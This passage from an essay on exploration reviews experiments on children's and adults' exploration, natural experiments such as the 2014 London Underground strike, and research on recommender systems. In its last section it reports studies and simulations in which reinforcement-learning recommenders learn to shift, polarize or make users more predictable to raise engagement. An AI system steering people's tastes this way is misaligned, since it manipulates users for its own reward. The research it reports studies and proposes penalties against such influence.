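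In the block experiments, the children's advantage over adults was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers tested players on blue blocks instead of yellow ones, so the children may have learned about particular blocks rather than a general rule. Liquin and Gopnik also suggest that children may enjoy making a machine do something, even when it shows a sad face. A child who explores for that reason still gets the information, but her behaviour would be weaker evidence of a drive to learn.

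### When older people explore better

Other tasks give children no such advantage. Giron and colleagues analysed the choices of 281 people aged 5 to 55 who searched a grid of 64 tiles for rewards. Neighbouring tiles had similar values, and players had 25 choices in each round. The five- and six-year-olds opened more different tiles than older players, but the researchers measured no benefit from this extra exploration. Average reward rose with age (a correlation of 0.51), and older players also found better tiles.

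The difference from the zaff task probably arises because assuming that tiles near a bad one are also bad helps on the grid, while a similar assumption about zaffs misleads participants.

To separate kinds of exploration, Giron and colleagues modelled the value that a player gives each tile as

*q* = *m* + *β*√*v*

where *m* is the reward she expects, *v* measures how uncertain she is, and *β* is how much she values trying uncertain things. Random choice, measured by the temperature *τ*, fell until about age 8. The bonus for uncertainty fell until about 9, and players' tendency to generalize from one tile to others rose until about 13. After that, the researchers found no clear change in any of the three. So the comparison with cooling holds up, but what cools is a person's whole way of learning, which changes a lot in early childhood and little in adulthood. Giron and colleagues compared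 different people at different ages and did not follow anyone as they grew up.

Adults may also be avoiding uncertain rewards rather than novelty itself. Nussenbaum (2022) tested 122 people aged 8 to 27 on a task that separates how new an option is from how uncertain its reward is. Exploration fell with age, but people of all ages favoured new options to a similar degree. Children ignored the uncertainty of rewards, and aversion to it grew with age. An adult who stays with her usual restaurant may like new places as much as she did at ten but be less willing to risk a bad dinner.

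Adolescents also begin to explore at better moments. *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence* describes a task in which information was useful for many later choices or only a few. During adolescence, people began to seek information mainly when many choices remained, as the diner with 50 meals left should. Harhen (2026), in *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood*, also found that children and adolescents formed coarser pictures of how an environment was organized than adults did.

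These experiments all use reward games, but children at home are seldom trying to maximize points. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (Colantonio, Bass and colleagues, 2025) combined five studies of freer play, with 432 children aged 3 to 11. It classed each action as staying with the same thing, switching to another or stopping. Contrary to the cooling hypothesis, older children switched more (a correlation of 0.16 with age) and stayed less (−0.18). The pattern came from the two studies of unfamiliar digital toys, where the correlations were 0.29 and −0.25. It did not appear when children opened envelopes of small objects or picked science facts to hear. Older children also remembered more about how the digital toys worked.

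These correlations are small, and a child who flips back and forth between two buttons counts as switching often without having tried much. Still, they rule out a steady decline in exploration from age three. The evidence is firmer for a narrower finding, that young children are more willing than adults to try something they expect to go badly. This helps them learn in settings where people who avoid an option can't find out whether they were wrong about it.

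### Free afternoons and city streets

Laboratory tasks last minutes, but the claim about unoptimized space concerns how children spend their time over years. In *Less-structured time in children's daily lives predicts self-directed executive functioning*, Barker, Semenov and colleagues (2014) asked parents of 67 six-year-olds to record what their child had done in each waking half hour of the past week. Lessons, organized sports practice, homework and chores counted as structured time. Free play, reading, outings, parties and screens counted as less-structured time. The children had about 6 hours of structured time and 32 hours of less-structured time that week.

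The researchers then asked each child to name as many animals as possible in a minute, and as many foods. A child who runs out of breakfast foods has to notice this and switch to another group, such as desserts, without being told. Barker and colleagues scored these switches as a measure of self-directed control. Children who spent more time in less-structured activities scored higher, after adjusting for age, sex, family income and vocabulary. Less-structured time accounted for about 7% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared of 0.07). Children who spent more time in structured activities scored lower, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Neither kind of time predicted performance on two tasks in which the children followed instructions.

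That is roughly what Mill would expect, since children who practised directing themselves were better at it but no better at following instructions. But this is only a correlation, and parents may give more freedom to children who already handle it well. The relationship was absent in the oldest quarter of the sample, and most of the families were affluent. *What are the kids doing?*, a later study of young children's activities at home, described it as unknown whether the pattern holds below the age of six. Barker and colleagues suggested randomly assigning children to more and less structured summer camps to test whether free time causes the difference.

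Less-structured time is also not the same as unoptimized space. Social events and visits to places such as museums and libraries, which adults often arrange, best predicted the scores, while playing alone did not predict them. The researchers counted online video as less structured because no adult was directing it, even if a recommender picked every clip. The main result held when they left out screen time, so screen time did not produce it, but the study cannot show whether an hour with a feed has the same effect on a child as an hour in the garden.

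In *Real-World Exploration Increases Across Adolescence and Relates to Affect, Risk Taking*, Natalie Saragosa-Harris, Catherine Hartley and colleagues tracked the locations of 58 people aged 13 to 27 in New York City over three months and measured how varied their daily movements were. Movement was most varied among participants close to legal adulthood. Participants of all ages reported better moods on days when they explored more. Those who explored more overall had more social connections and, among adolescents but not adults, took more risks.

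A common measure for such data is roaming entropy, which *An Ecological Momentary Assessment Approach of Environmental Triggers* uses as a marker of exploratory movement. In its simplest form it is

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of time a person spends in each place. A girl who divides her day equally between home and school scores 1, and if she divides it equally among four places, she scores 2. She scores the same 2 if she found the places herself or if her father drove her to four appointments.

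The New York results are correlational too. Going out may improve people's mood, but people may also go out more when they are already in a good mood. Those near eighteen may roam more because their parents and the law have just begun to let them. *Exploration and Risk-Taking*, an Association for Psychological Science podcast about the study, presents exploration as a way to gain knowledge by meeting new things. However, the researchers measured where people went and how they felt, not what they learned about the city or themselves.

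In an interview for PsychTalks' *Do we ever stop being curious?* (2026), Gopnik said, without naming a particular study, that children now stay much closer to home than they used to, and that teenagers go out and explore less and are more anxious. She attributed this to adults protecting children too much and repeatedly telling them how dangerous the world is. Barker and colleagues (2014) described a shift over fifty years from free social play to media and adult-led activities. If both accounts are right, children were losing unoptimized space well before feeds ranked by machine learning became common, so a decline in free play today cannot be assumed to be an effect of AI.

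### From toys to tastes

Whether something is a zaff doesn't depend on what the player thinks of it. Someone else set the rule, the machine shows the result at once, and the experimenter can check the player's answer. But a person learning what she wants has to judge her own reaction, sometimes months later, and nobody else has the right answer.

For tastes that people discover, this gap is fairly small. To explain their experiment, Liquin and Gopnik describe someone who eats a bad banana and bologna pizza, decides that fruit doesn't belong on pizza, and never learns that she would have loved pineapple and ham. The steps are the same as with the blocks and the imaginary fruit. A child who tries more foods and instruments will probably discover more that she likes, though none of the experiments with machines and grids measured liking.

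The inference is much weaker for preferences that people construct. A boy who plays the accordion for a year may come to love it because of that year, and he might have loved the cello just as much. He had no hidden rule to discover through more exploration. Exploring might still give him practice in noticing what he enjoys and deciding for himself. Barker and colleagues' food-naming test comes closest to that skill, but naming foods is very different from choosing a career or a religion. This research therefore supports the case for protecting a child's open future only indirectly.

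A closer test would compare children who specialize early in one sport or subject with children who sample several first, because it could measure whether they stay with their choice and are glad of it. It would have to account for talent and ambitious parents, since either can lead a child to specialize early.

None of the experiments on blocks, grids and toys tested whether a feed or an AI companion changes how children explore. Liquin and Gopnik's results suggest looking at whether these technologies narrow or widen what children try. If a feed stopped showing a ten-year-old anything about astronomy after she skipped two dull videos, it would keep her away from the subject much as the adults kept away from the white spotted blocks, even though she might have been willing to try a third video. A companion that suggested a night with a telescope could instead lead her to explore more.

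## Natural experiments in which adults had to try something new

The adults who avoided the white spotted blocks were playing for a few cents in a game that lasted minutes. People travel to work hundreds of times a year, so finding a better route matters more, and they can look for one on any morning. To learn whether people do look, economists have used natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that change some people's options more than others'.

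### Two days without the Underground

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. All were open again on the 7th, so commuters who had already found their best route had good reason to return to it.

In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) tracked individual commuters by the numbers on their Oyster cards, the rechargeable cards used for about 80% of journeys. The records show where and when each passenger entered and left the network. From four weeks of data, the researchers selected 18,113 cards whose holders travelled every normal working morning and on at least one strike day. They defined a commuter's usual journey as the pair of stations she used most often before the strike. They then compared how much disrupted and undisrupted commuters changed their behaviour, so that anything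 affecting both groups equally would cancel out.

It was hard to tell who had been disrupted, because the cards do not record where passengers change trains. The researchers preferred to define disrupted commuters as those who deviated from their usual journey during the strike. After the strike, these commuters' chance of making their usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more than other commuters' did. Among people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, the share travelling between different stations on 14 February was 5.4 points higher in the disrupted group. The University of Cambridge summarized this as about one commuter in 20 keeping a new route.

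That figure may be too high. Someone about to start work at another office might have changed her journey during the strike and afterwards for that reason alone. Commuters didn't choose which stations closed, so a comparison based on closures avoids this problem, and gives a gap of 2.6 points instead of 5.4. But it underestimates the effect, because it counts people who lost only a connecting station as undisrupted. The true share may lie between the two. The data also end about a week after the strike, so they don't show how many people kept their new routes for years. The published version of the study used a larger sample, which Ormerod's *Mind the gap* puts at nearly 100,000 commuters.

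Two days is probably too short to form a new habit, and some commuters seem to have compared their options deliberately. One had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike this person tried starting from Elverson Road, then alternated between the two stations before settling on Elverson Road.

The Underground map helps explain why people had missed better routes. It shows the order of stations along each line but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many passengers pay to ride between them. For each station, Larcom and colleagues measured how much the map distorted distances to other stations within two kilometres. In most of their comparisons, disrupted commuters were more likely to change stations where the distortion was greater. People who had been using slower lines were also more likely to switch,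 though the evidence for this was weaker. Both results suggest that commuters had lacked information and got it by travelling.

### The price of one morning's trial

People may have had good reason not to look. Trying a new route takes effort and might make someone late, so a sensible commuter could stop searching before she finds the best one. Larcom and colleagues tested this explanation with a rule from the economist Martin Weitzman. A person should try an unknown option if the cost of the trial is less than

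∫ (*x* − *z*) d*F*(*x*), taken over all values of *x* above *z*

where *z* is the value of her present route, *x* is the value of the new one, and *F* describes how likely each value of *x* is. This is the average improvement she can expect, with disappointing routes counted as zero because she can go back to the old one. The diner with 50 meals left was following the same logic.

The estimate of this improvement comes from travel times. After the strike, disrupted commuters' journeys became about 20 seconds shorter relative to other people's, or 40 seconds a day, an average that includes those who found nothing better. If the saving lasts four years, it is worth about £380, based on the value of commuting time in an earlier study of life satisfaction. Search costs could explain the commuters' behaviour only if they would refuse £300 to try another route for a single morning.

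The £380 estimate depends on generous assumptions. Forty seconds every weekday for four years comes to less than 12 hours, so an hour of commuting would have to be worth more than £30. In the preferred comparison, more than half of the 20 seconds came from undisrupted commuters' journeys getting slower. But if the saving were half as large and an hour were worth only £10, one morning's trial would still be worth nearly £60, so the argument against search costs as the explanation still holds, though less strongly. In the published version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) say more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain what people did.

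Larcom and colleagues conclude that commuters were satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for stopping at an option that is good enough. They suggest that people may be too pessimistic about routes they haven't tried, just as Delaney and colleagues' shoppers undervalued the fruits they hadn't bought. The strike may also have made trying a new route less risky, because commuters who arrive late during a strike have an excuse they wouldn't have on an ordinary day.

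The researchers also asked whether the time saved on new routes outweighed the delays from the strike. The strike added 4.5 minutes to the average disrupted commuter's journey each way. If 5% of these commuters found a better route and used it for four years, each of them would have to save 37 seconds a day to make up for everyone's delays. The measured saving was 40 seconds a day when averaged over all disrupted commuters, including the 95% who found no better route. The strike therefore seems to have reduced total travel time, provided that people kept their new routes. The calculation leaves out people who stayed at home and businesses that lost customers, so it does not show that the strike benefited London as a whole.

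These people were free to experiment and had a strong reason to, but they mostly didn't, even though no recommender had kept them on their old routes. Protecting unoptimized space therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will explore it. A person may fill it with the same walk, the same lunch and the same few records. Lack of slack may be part of the reason, because someone who has to be at her desk by nine can't easily risk a bad route, but the study did not test this.

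The Oyster records also support Delaney and colleagues' point that steady behaviour is weak evidence of a true preference. Some commuters had made the same trip every morning until two days of closures ended the routine.

### German buses and Australian home offices

Research elsewhere has found the same thing as the Underground study, which strengthens the case for a general claim. *Striking Evidence* (Beestermöller, Jessen-Thiesen and Sandkamp, 2023) examines strikes by German train drivers in October and November 2014. Inter-city buses had been free to compete with the railway only since January 2013, so many passengers had never taken one. The researchers obtained all the bookings that the largest bus company sold between 33 cities over nearly four months, and compared routes by the share of trains the strikes had cancelled.

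On a route with the average share of cancellations, about half of all trains, bus ticket sales rose by 32% in the first wave of strikes and remained 8% higher after the last wave. This lasting increase is only weakly statistically significant, but it is clearer for departures from Friday to Sunday, when more people travel for leisure and may accept a longer trip for a lower price. Bus fares on the affected routes were, if anything, higher during the strikes, so cheap offers don't explain the rise.

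Economists call travel an experience good, meaning that people can judge it properly only by using it. A timetable shows how long a bus ride takes but not whether a particular passenger will mind it. The German result therefore looks a little more like people discovering a taste than the London one does. But Beestermöller and colleagues give two reasons why a passenger might stay with the bus. She may have found it more pleasant than she expected, or she may have already done the work of looking up stops and learning how to book. The ticket data cannot separate these reasons. Also, because the buses were so new, some of these passengers would probably have tried them soon anyway.

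Lockdowns forced a much longer trial of working from home. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, used an annual survey that had asked Australians about working from home since 2002. They compared office workers in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, who spent an average of 143 more days in lockdown, with office workers in the rest of the country. Before 2020, the two groups worked at home about equally often. The longer lockdowns raised the share of hours worked at home by 28 percentage points during 2020 and 2021. In 2022 and 2023, after restrictions ended, the share was still 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been, or about half a day a week. Most people who had been fully remote went back to the office for part of the week.

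Longer lockdowns had larger lasting effects. Victoria had 206 more days of lockdown than the comparison states and kept a 12-point increase, while the Australian Capital Territory had 46 more days and kept no reliable increase.

A national lockdown of about six weeks in 2020 covered every Australian state, so office workers in both groups had a chance to find out what working at home was like. The lasting gap between the groups measures the effect of many more weeks of it, and Ketter and colleagues trace much of that effect to things other than workers discovering that they liked it. Employers in the locked-down cities gave up office space and advertised more jobs with home working. Workers searched for monitors and office chairs, and those who moved house after the lockdowns settled about 38 kilometres further from the city centre than movers elsewhere. People who live far from the office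 have a good reason to work at home whether or not they enjoy it. Others may have already known they would like it and needed only their employer's permission.

A short disruption is better evidence of discovery because people have less time to rearrange their lives around it.

### A coin toss for life decisions

Careers and marriages matter more than bus rides and desks, but a strike doesn't make people try a different one. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) ran a randomized experiment on such choices. It was a true experiment rather than a natural one, because chance decided which instruction each person received. On Levitt's website, people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on whether to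 quit a job and 1,686 on whether to end a relationship.

Some people followed the result of their coin toss. Two months later, those who had tossed heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to report a change than those who had tossed tails. The effect was about a third as large for important decisions.

People who make changes differ from those who don't, so Levitt could not simply compare how happy the two groups were. Instead, he estimated the effect of a change on happiness as

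(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

with adjustments for age, income and other characteristics. If heads led an extra 12 people in 100 to change, for instance, and the heads group was 0.24 points happier on average, the estimated effect would be 0.24 ÷ 0.12 = 2 points for each person whom the coin had swayed.

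At six months, important changes had raised happiness by a large and statistically significant amount. At two months, the estimate was positive but too imprecise to be strong evidence. People who are torn between two options should do about equally well with either. Because those who made a big change ended up happier, Levitt suspects that people are too cautious about such changes. In the published version, he adds that people told to change were more likely to say they had decided correctly and would make the same choice again.

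The volunteers were mostly young, male, educated and familiar with Levitt's popular work, and they had come to a website to let a coin advise them. Only 8,159 completed the six-month survey, and any bias in who replied could be magnified because the formula divides by a small number when few people obey the coin. If happy people who had tossed heads were slightly more likely to reply, a spurious gap of 0.1 points would become an effect of about 0.8. Levitt checked for such biases using surveys of participants' friends and relatives, and thinks they affect the happiness estimates less than the estimates of how many people obeyed the coin. The study is still good evidence about undecided people who are willing to toss a coin, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

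The result of the coin toss did not depend on anything about the participant, so it is the closest these studies come to undirected trial. But the toss did not introduce any new options, because the participants were already thinking about quitting or leaving. If Levitt is right, a friend who told every undecided person to make the change would have done better than the coin, and software could give the same advice.

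### From routes to tastes

Tim Willems, one of the Underground researchers, told the University of Cambridge that perhaps people shouldn't be too frustrated "that others sometimes take decisions for us". The strike only removed options, though. Commuters still chose their own replacements and could go back after two days. Someone could also use his reasoning to defend an AI agent that picks new things for people, or a video feed that inserts unfamiliar clips. However, an agent that keeps choosing gives its user new experiences but less practice in looking for them, which was Mill's concern.

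Commuters could have found faster routes without a strike. They already wanted to get to work quickly, and Transport for London had an online journey planner that could compare travel times. But a person who thinks she knows the way has no reason to open the planner, so software would have had to interrupt her habit to produce the same benefit without the delays. Larcom and colleagues suggest that planners could nudge people to experiment.

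Travel time doesn't measure everything people value in a journey. Larcom and colleagues mention one commuter who took a boat along the Thames during the strike and thought it was a great journey, and another who enjoyed walking from Liverpool Street instead of enduring the Circle Line. A system set to minimize travel time might never have suggested either route. It could learn to account for pleasant views if enough people reported caring about them, but the boat passenger may not have known he cared about them until he took the boat.

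The evidence from strikes carries over fairly well to tastes that people discover. It carries over less well to tastes that people construct, because sticking with a new option no longer shows that it was better. Larcom and colleagues offer port as another example of the benefits of forced experimentation. Early in the eighteenth century, the Royal Navy blocked French harbours, and British drinkers who could no longer get French wine turned to port and came to love it. Perhaps port had suited them better all along. Or perhaps years of drinking it taught them to like it, and a blockade of Portugal would have left them equally devoted to something else. Commuters can time two routes to Canary Wharf to find out which is faster, but the drinkers could compare port with claret only by taste, and drinking port had already changed their taste.

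## Models and simulations of recommenders that change tastes

A recommender can raise its score by changing its users' tastes. The Royal Navy's blockade of French harbours also changed tastes, but the navy did not intend to make people love port and gained nothing when they did.

Suppose a video service can show a user either gardening videos or political arguments. Gardening videos earn 5 points of engagement every session. Political arguments earn 3 points in each of the first four sessions, then 8 points a session once the user has acquired a taste for them. If the service plans four sessions ahead, it will choose gardening, which earns 20 points to the arguments' 12. If it plans twenty sessions ahead, it will choose the arguments, which earn 140 points (4 × 3 + 16 × 8) to gardening's 100. The arguments' total first exceeds gardening's at the seventh session, by 36 to 35.

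To find this out, the software only has to learn that people who saw a few sessions of rows clicked more afterwards. It can do so without a concept of taste, and without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which bring the most total reward, is good at finding such patterns.

For the diner and the unknown restaurant, a longer horizon was the cure. Here, it also makes it worthwhile to change the customer.

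Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their theorem covers a user who has two possible sets of tastes and cannot go back once she has changed. It assumes that her current tastes determine the current reward, as they do when the reward is clicks. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal plan over a long enough horizon changes her tastes. In the video example, the average is 8 with the change and 5 without it. The service gives up 2 points a session for four sessions, then gains 3 a session for as long as she stays.

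The arithmetic doesn't show that she is worse off. If the content that took time to appeal to her were opera instead of political rows, the recommender would seem like a patient teacher, even though the numbers were the same. The 2024 paper makes this point about one of its own examples, noting that the influence can seem welcome if the same mathematics is given a different story.

### Forecasting a change in taste

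Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to look for such effects before a company releases a recommender. They describe a user's preferences as a vector *u*, which is a list of numbers, and each item as a vector *x* of the same length. Engagement is the dot product of the two:

*u* · *x* = *u*₁*x*₁ + *u*₂*x*₂ + …

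For example, someone who rates gardening at 2 and politics at −1 has the preferences (2, −1). A video about the politics of allotments, with the features (1, 1), scores 2 − 1 = 1 for her. If her liking for politics later rises to 3, the same video scores 2 + 3 = 5.

A recommender never observes *u*, only what it showed and what the user picked. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict each choice from the earlier feeds and choices. The network estimates the user's current preferences, and a fixed formula converts them into the probability that she picks each item. To predict choices well over time, the network has to learn how preferences change.

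To test a new recommender, the researchers let it interact with this network. The recommender shows a feed, the network simulates a choice, and the choice joins the user's history before the next round. Repeating this many times produces a forecast of how the user's preferences would change. In earlier simulations, researchers wrote the rules for how tastes change, whereas this method learns them from data that companies already hold. Someone still has to supply the formula that links preferences to choices.

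A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. The 2022 study avoids defining bad changes and instead lists "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers are willing to trust. A recommender that takes people far from these deserves a closer look. One candidate is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is what the researchers call natural preference shifts, which are the changes she would undergo with a feed that picked items at random. The distance from a safe shift is

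Σ (*u*(now) · *x* − *u*(safe) · *x*)

summed over the items she chooses. If she now gets 5 from a video that would have given her −1 under the safe preferences, that video adds 6.

The researchers then trained recommenders with a penalty for this distance. In practice, these recommenders maximize the sum of three scores, which rate the same choices by the user's current tastes, her initial tastes and the tastes she would have had with a random feed.

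### What the simulated recommenders did

The researchers tested this on simulated users because they needed to be able to check the users' true preferences. The users' tastes changed according to a rule adapted from an economic model, in which people drift toward preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. These users expected future feeds to resemble the most common items in the current one. The researchers also made users more predictable when their tastes fell in either of two regions, so that a recommender could earn more reward by moving them there.

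The long-horizon recommenders used reinforcement learning to maximize the total over a series of feeds, while the short-horizon ones optimized only for the next choice.

| Tastes used to judge the choices | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalized | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
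| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one small region. By the end, these users were choosing things they would, on balance, have disliked if their tastes had developed under a random feed. The short-horizon recommender pushed preferences in the same direction, but not as far.

The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts. The researchers call the loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would consider small. Compared with the ordinary short-horizon recommender, the loss is only about 8%. The penalized systems' high sums are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers trained the systems to maximize that sum. The results show that the training worked, but not whether the sum measures anything users care about.

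A company cannot look up anyone's true preferences, so it would have to train and judge its recommender with the learned network. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalized recommender still scored well above the unpenalized one. But the network's error was largest for the unpenalized recommender, the one a company would most need to flag. The network gave it a sum of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. It also estimated that users with random-feed tastes would have mildly liked their choices (1.48), when they would have disliked them (−1.83).

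### Short horizons and feedback loops

Other researchers had already argued that learning systems can gain by changing the people they serve. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named the general problem "auto-induced distributional shift" in 2020. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, treat preference manipulation as one case of it. They add that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable, the incentive built into the 2022 simulation.

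Evans and Kasirzadeh called the political version "user tampering". Sparr (2022) describes their result in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, seeing opposing political views made simulated users more polarized, an effect that an earlier study had reported on social media. A simple reinforcement learning system learned to use this effect to polarize its users, though its designers had not set that as a goal.

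A recommender can shift tastes even if it doesn't plan ahead, so preventing it from planning would not solve the problem. Suppose a user likes astronomy and gardening equally, and comes to like a topic slightly more with each video she watches about it. A short-horizon feed shows her whichever topic has the better record of clicks. If she happens to click on gardening first, the feed shows her gardening the next day, she likes it a little more, and she clicks again, which makes the feed more likely to keep showing it. After a month she prefers gardening. The system had no incentive to change her tastes, and would have done as well if she had come to love astronomy.

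This is a feedback loop, in which a system learns from behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped to produce. The 2022 study cites simulations by Jiang, Chaney, Mansoury and their colleagues to show that short-horizon systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. Feedback loops also make it harder to tell whether a system found an interest or produced it. Ashton and Franklin add a third possibility, that the system has taught its users to behave in ways that help it meet its target.

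Clickbait shows another weakness of short horizons. A misleading headline wins a click today but makes the reader trust the feed less tomorrow. A system that optimizes only for today will always pick the misleading headline, while one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. According to the 2024 paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence people but hides the long-term harm of other kinds of influence, so no single length is safe.

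### Users who push back

The simulated users in the 2022 study had to pick something from every feed, whereas real people can ignore a recommendation or close the app. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who notices that her opinions are drifting and clicks less.

In their model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1. When a user clicks, her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' current opinions and the recommended content. When she doesn't click, the average excludes the content, and the other two share its weight. A passive user always clicks with the same probability. A reactive user's probability of clicking falls by a fixed factor whenever her opinion has moved too far from her original opinion.

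Suppose everyone starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at 1, and the weights are 0.4 for the original opinion, 0.1 for friends and 0.5 for content. If everyone always clicks, opinions settle at about 0.11. Suppose instead that one user is reactive and her friends are not. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push her past her limit, her probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. The weights for her original opinion and her friends then rescale to 0.8 and 0.2, so her opinion settles at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.11, or about −0.78. She escapes most of the platform's influence, but some still reaches her through her friends. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's earlier model included only the platform's direct influence. Without social influence, the reactive user would return all the way to −1.

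To protect herself, she gives up everything she enjoyed on the platform. The model subtracts her drift from her enjoyment, with a weight on each. If every click is worth one point, the reactive user in this example does better in the long run only if she gives enjoyment less than about 47% of the weight. In simulations where the platform tried something new every five rounds, it was more likely to find content close to her opinion, so she had less reason to cut back.

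People do adjust their behaviour to influence feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly to shape what the app showed them. But steering a feed toward what one already likes differs from clicking less to protect an opinion. The reactive user also has to notice her own drift, which may be difficult if it happens slowly.

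The model also counts every departure from the original opinion as a loss. A user who changed her mind after reading good arguments would score as badly as a user the feed had worn down. That may suit someone protecting a considered political view, but it would be a poor rule for someone still finding out what she wants.

Users can also leave. In *Stay or Stray* (2026), tastes stay fixed, but the rates at which mainstream and niche users return change along with the recommender. A platform's records could then show growing demand for mainstream content even though nobody's taste had changed. Users leaving can also remove the incentive to change their tastes. In the video example, if 40% of users quit for good after the four dull sessions, the political rows would earn an average of 12 + 0.6 × 128 = 88.8 points over twenty sessions, less than the 100 from gardening.

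### How simulated users differ from people

A simulation's results depend heavily on the rule it uses for how users respond. In the 2022 study, users move toward whatever they expect to see more of. In the user-tampering work, they react against opposing views. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, they are pulled back toward where they began, and in *Stay or Stray* they keep their tastes whatever happens. Each rule is plausible for some people and some subjects. Simulations can show what follows from a rule, but data on people are needed to learn which rule describes a teenager choosing music or a pensioner reading the news.

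The 2022 study deliberately used a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and its authors warned that real settings may not work this way. They expected real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as about the feed. The study also uses "preferences" to mean whatever drives a choice at that moment, which excludes long-term aims such as wanting to read more books. The experiment is good evidence that such an incentive can exist and that a penalty can counter it, but it doesn't estimate how much any real feed has changed anyone, which would require experiments on real users.

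Newer simulators learn more from real records, but this only partly solves the problem. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests one by editing users' histories. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a favourite category to one star, the simulator predicted much less interest in related items. This shows that it responds to evidence of a changed taste, but not that it can predict what would change the taste, because the researchers altered the user's reactions rather than what she saw. The paper calls the simulator a useful stand-in for rewards and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior".

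Simulations also often cover only a short time. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) used simulation because live tests can be too costly, and limited each session to 20 interactions. Someone may get bored within 20 videos, but a taste for port or political arguments could take months to form.

*HorizonBench* (2026) generates artificial histories in which events in a person's life change her preferences. Its developers set the generator's parameters using data that followed real people over time, and released the data for others to study. Such data could help researchers replace invented rules for how preferences change with measured ones. It could also help with the harder problem of working out how a person would have changed if no system had been steering her.

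### Why a random feed?

To set a baseline for changed tastes, Carroll and colleagues started from an ideal user who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. No such person exists, so they used a random feed as an approximation. Its clear advantage is that nobody picks the items to produce a result. If a user grows fond of political arguments that appear by chance, the recommender's target cannot be the reason.

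But a random feed still influences people. In the 2022 simulation, users' tastes stayed fairly spread out under a random feed, but they drifted toward the region opposite the one the other recommenders favoured. The effect also depends on the catalogue. If 80% of the videos on a service are political arguments, a random feed will mostly show those. Few people would choose to live with a random feed, either. Without a recommender, someone would ask friends, search for a subject or read a book, and each of these would lead her somewhere different. A random feed removes the user's own purposes along with the system's.

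The comparison is therefore most useful as a warning. A large gap between a recommender and a random feed shows that the recommender is affecting people in some way that should be investigated. It is much harder to justify treating the random feed's result as what the person would have wanted.

Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning behind natural shifts promising but the execution lacking, because some people welcome the changes that a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. If a recipe app slowly taught this author to enjoy mushrooms, the penalty would count that welcome change as a fault, because a random selection of recipes might not have produced it.

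This case differs from the political rows because the author has a meta-preference in favour of the change. Ashton and Franklin distinguish enjoying something from being glad to enjoy it, so a guilty pleasure is a taste that a person would rather not have. People also care how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to learn to like mushrooms by cooking them, but object if an app changed their taste by hiding the other recipes.

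The same problem arises more generally when designers decide whose judgement an AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible answers in 2024.

| Tastes that the AI serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's tastes at each moment | Can reward changing her |
| Her tastes at the end | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Her tastes at the start | Can lock them in, or make her later self miserable |
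| The tastes she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Her tastes at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter their course | Often permits little but doing nothing |
| Her tastes at the next step only | Still allows clickbait |
| One set of tastes that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| Every set of tastes she could have, none of which may lose out | Often permits nothing but doing nothing |

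Serving a person's initial tastes can keep them in a life they hate, though it sounds like the safest of these options. The paper illustrates this with Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was. It would ignore what he had learned from trying poetry, which, like the diner's unknown restaurant, he had to try before he could judge it.

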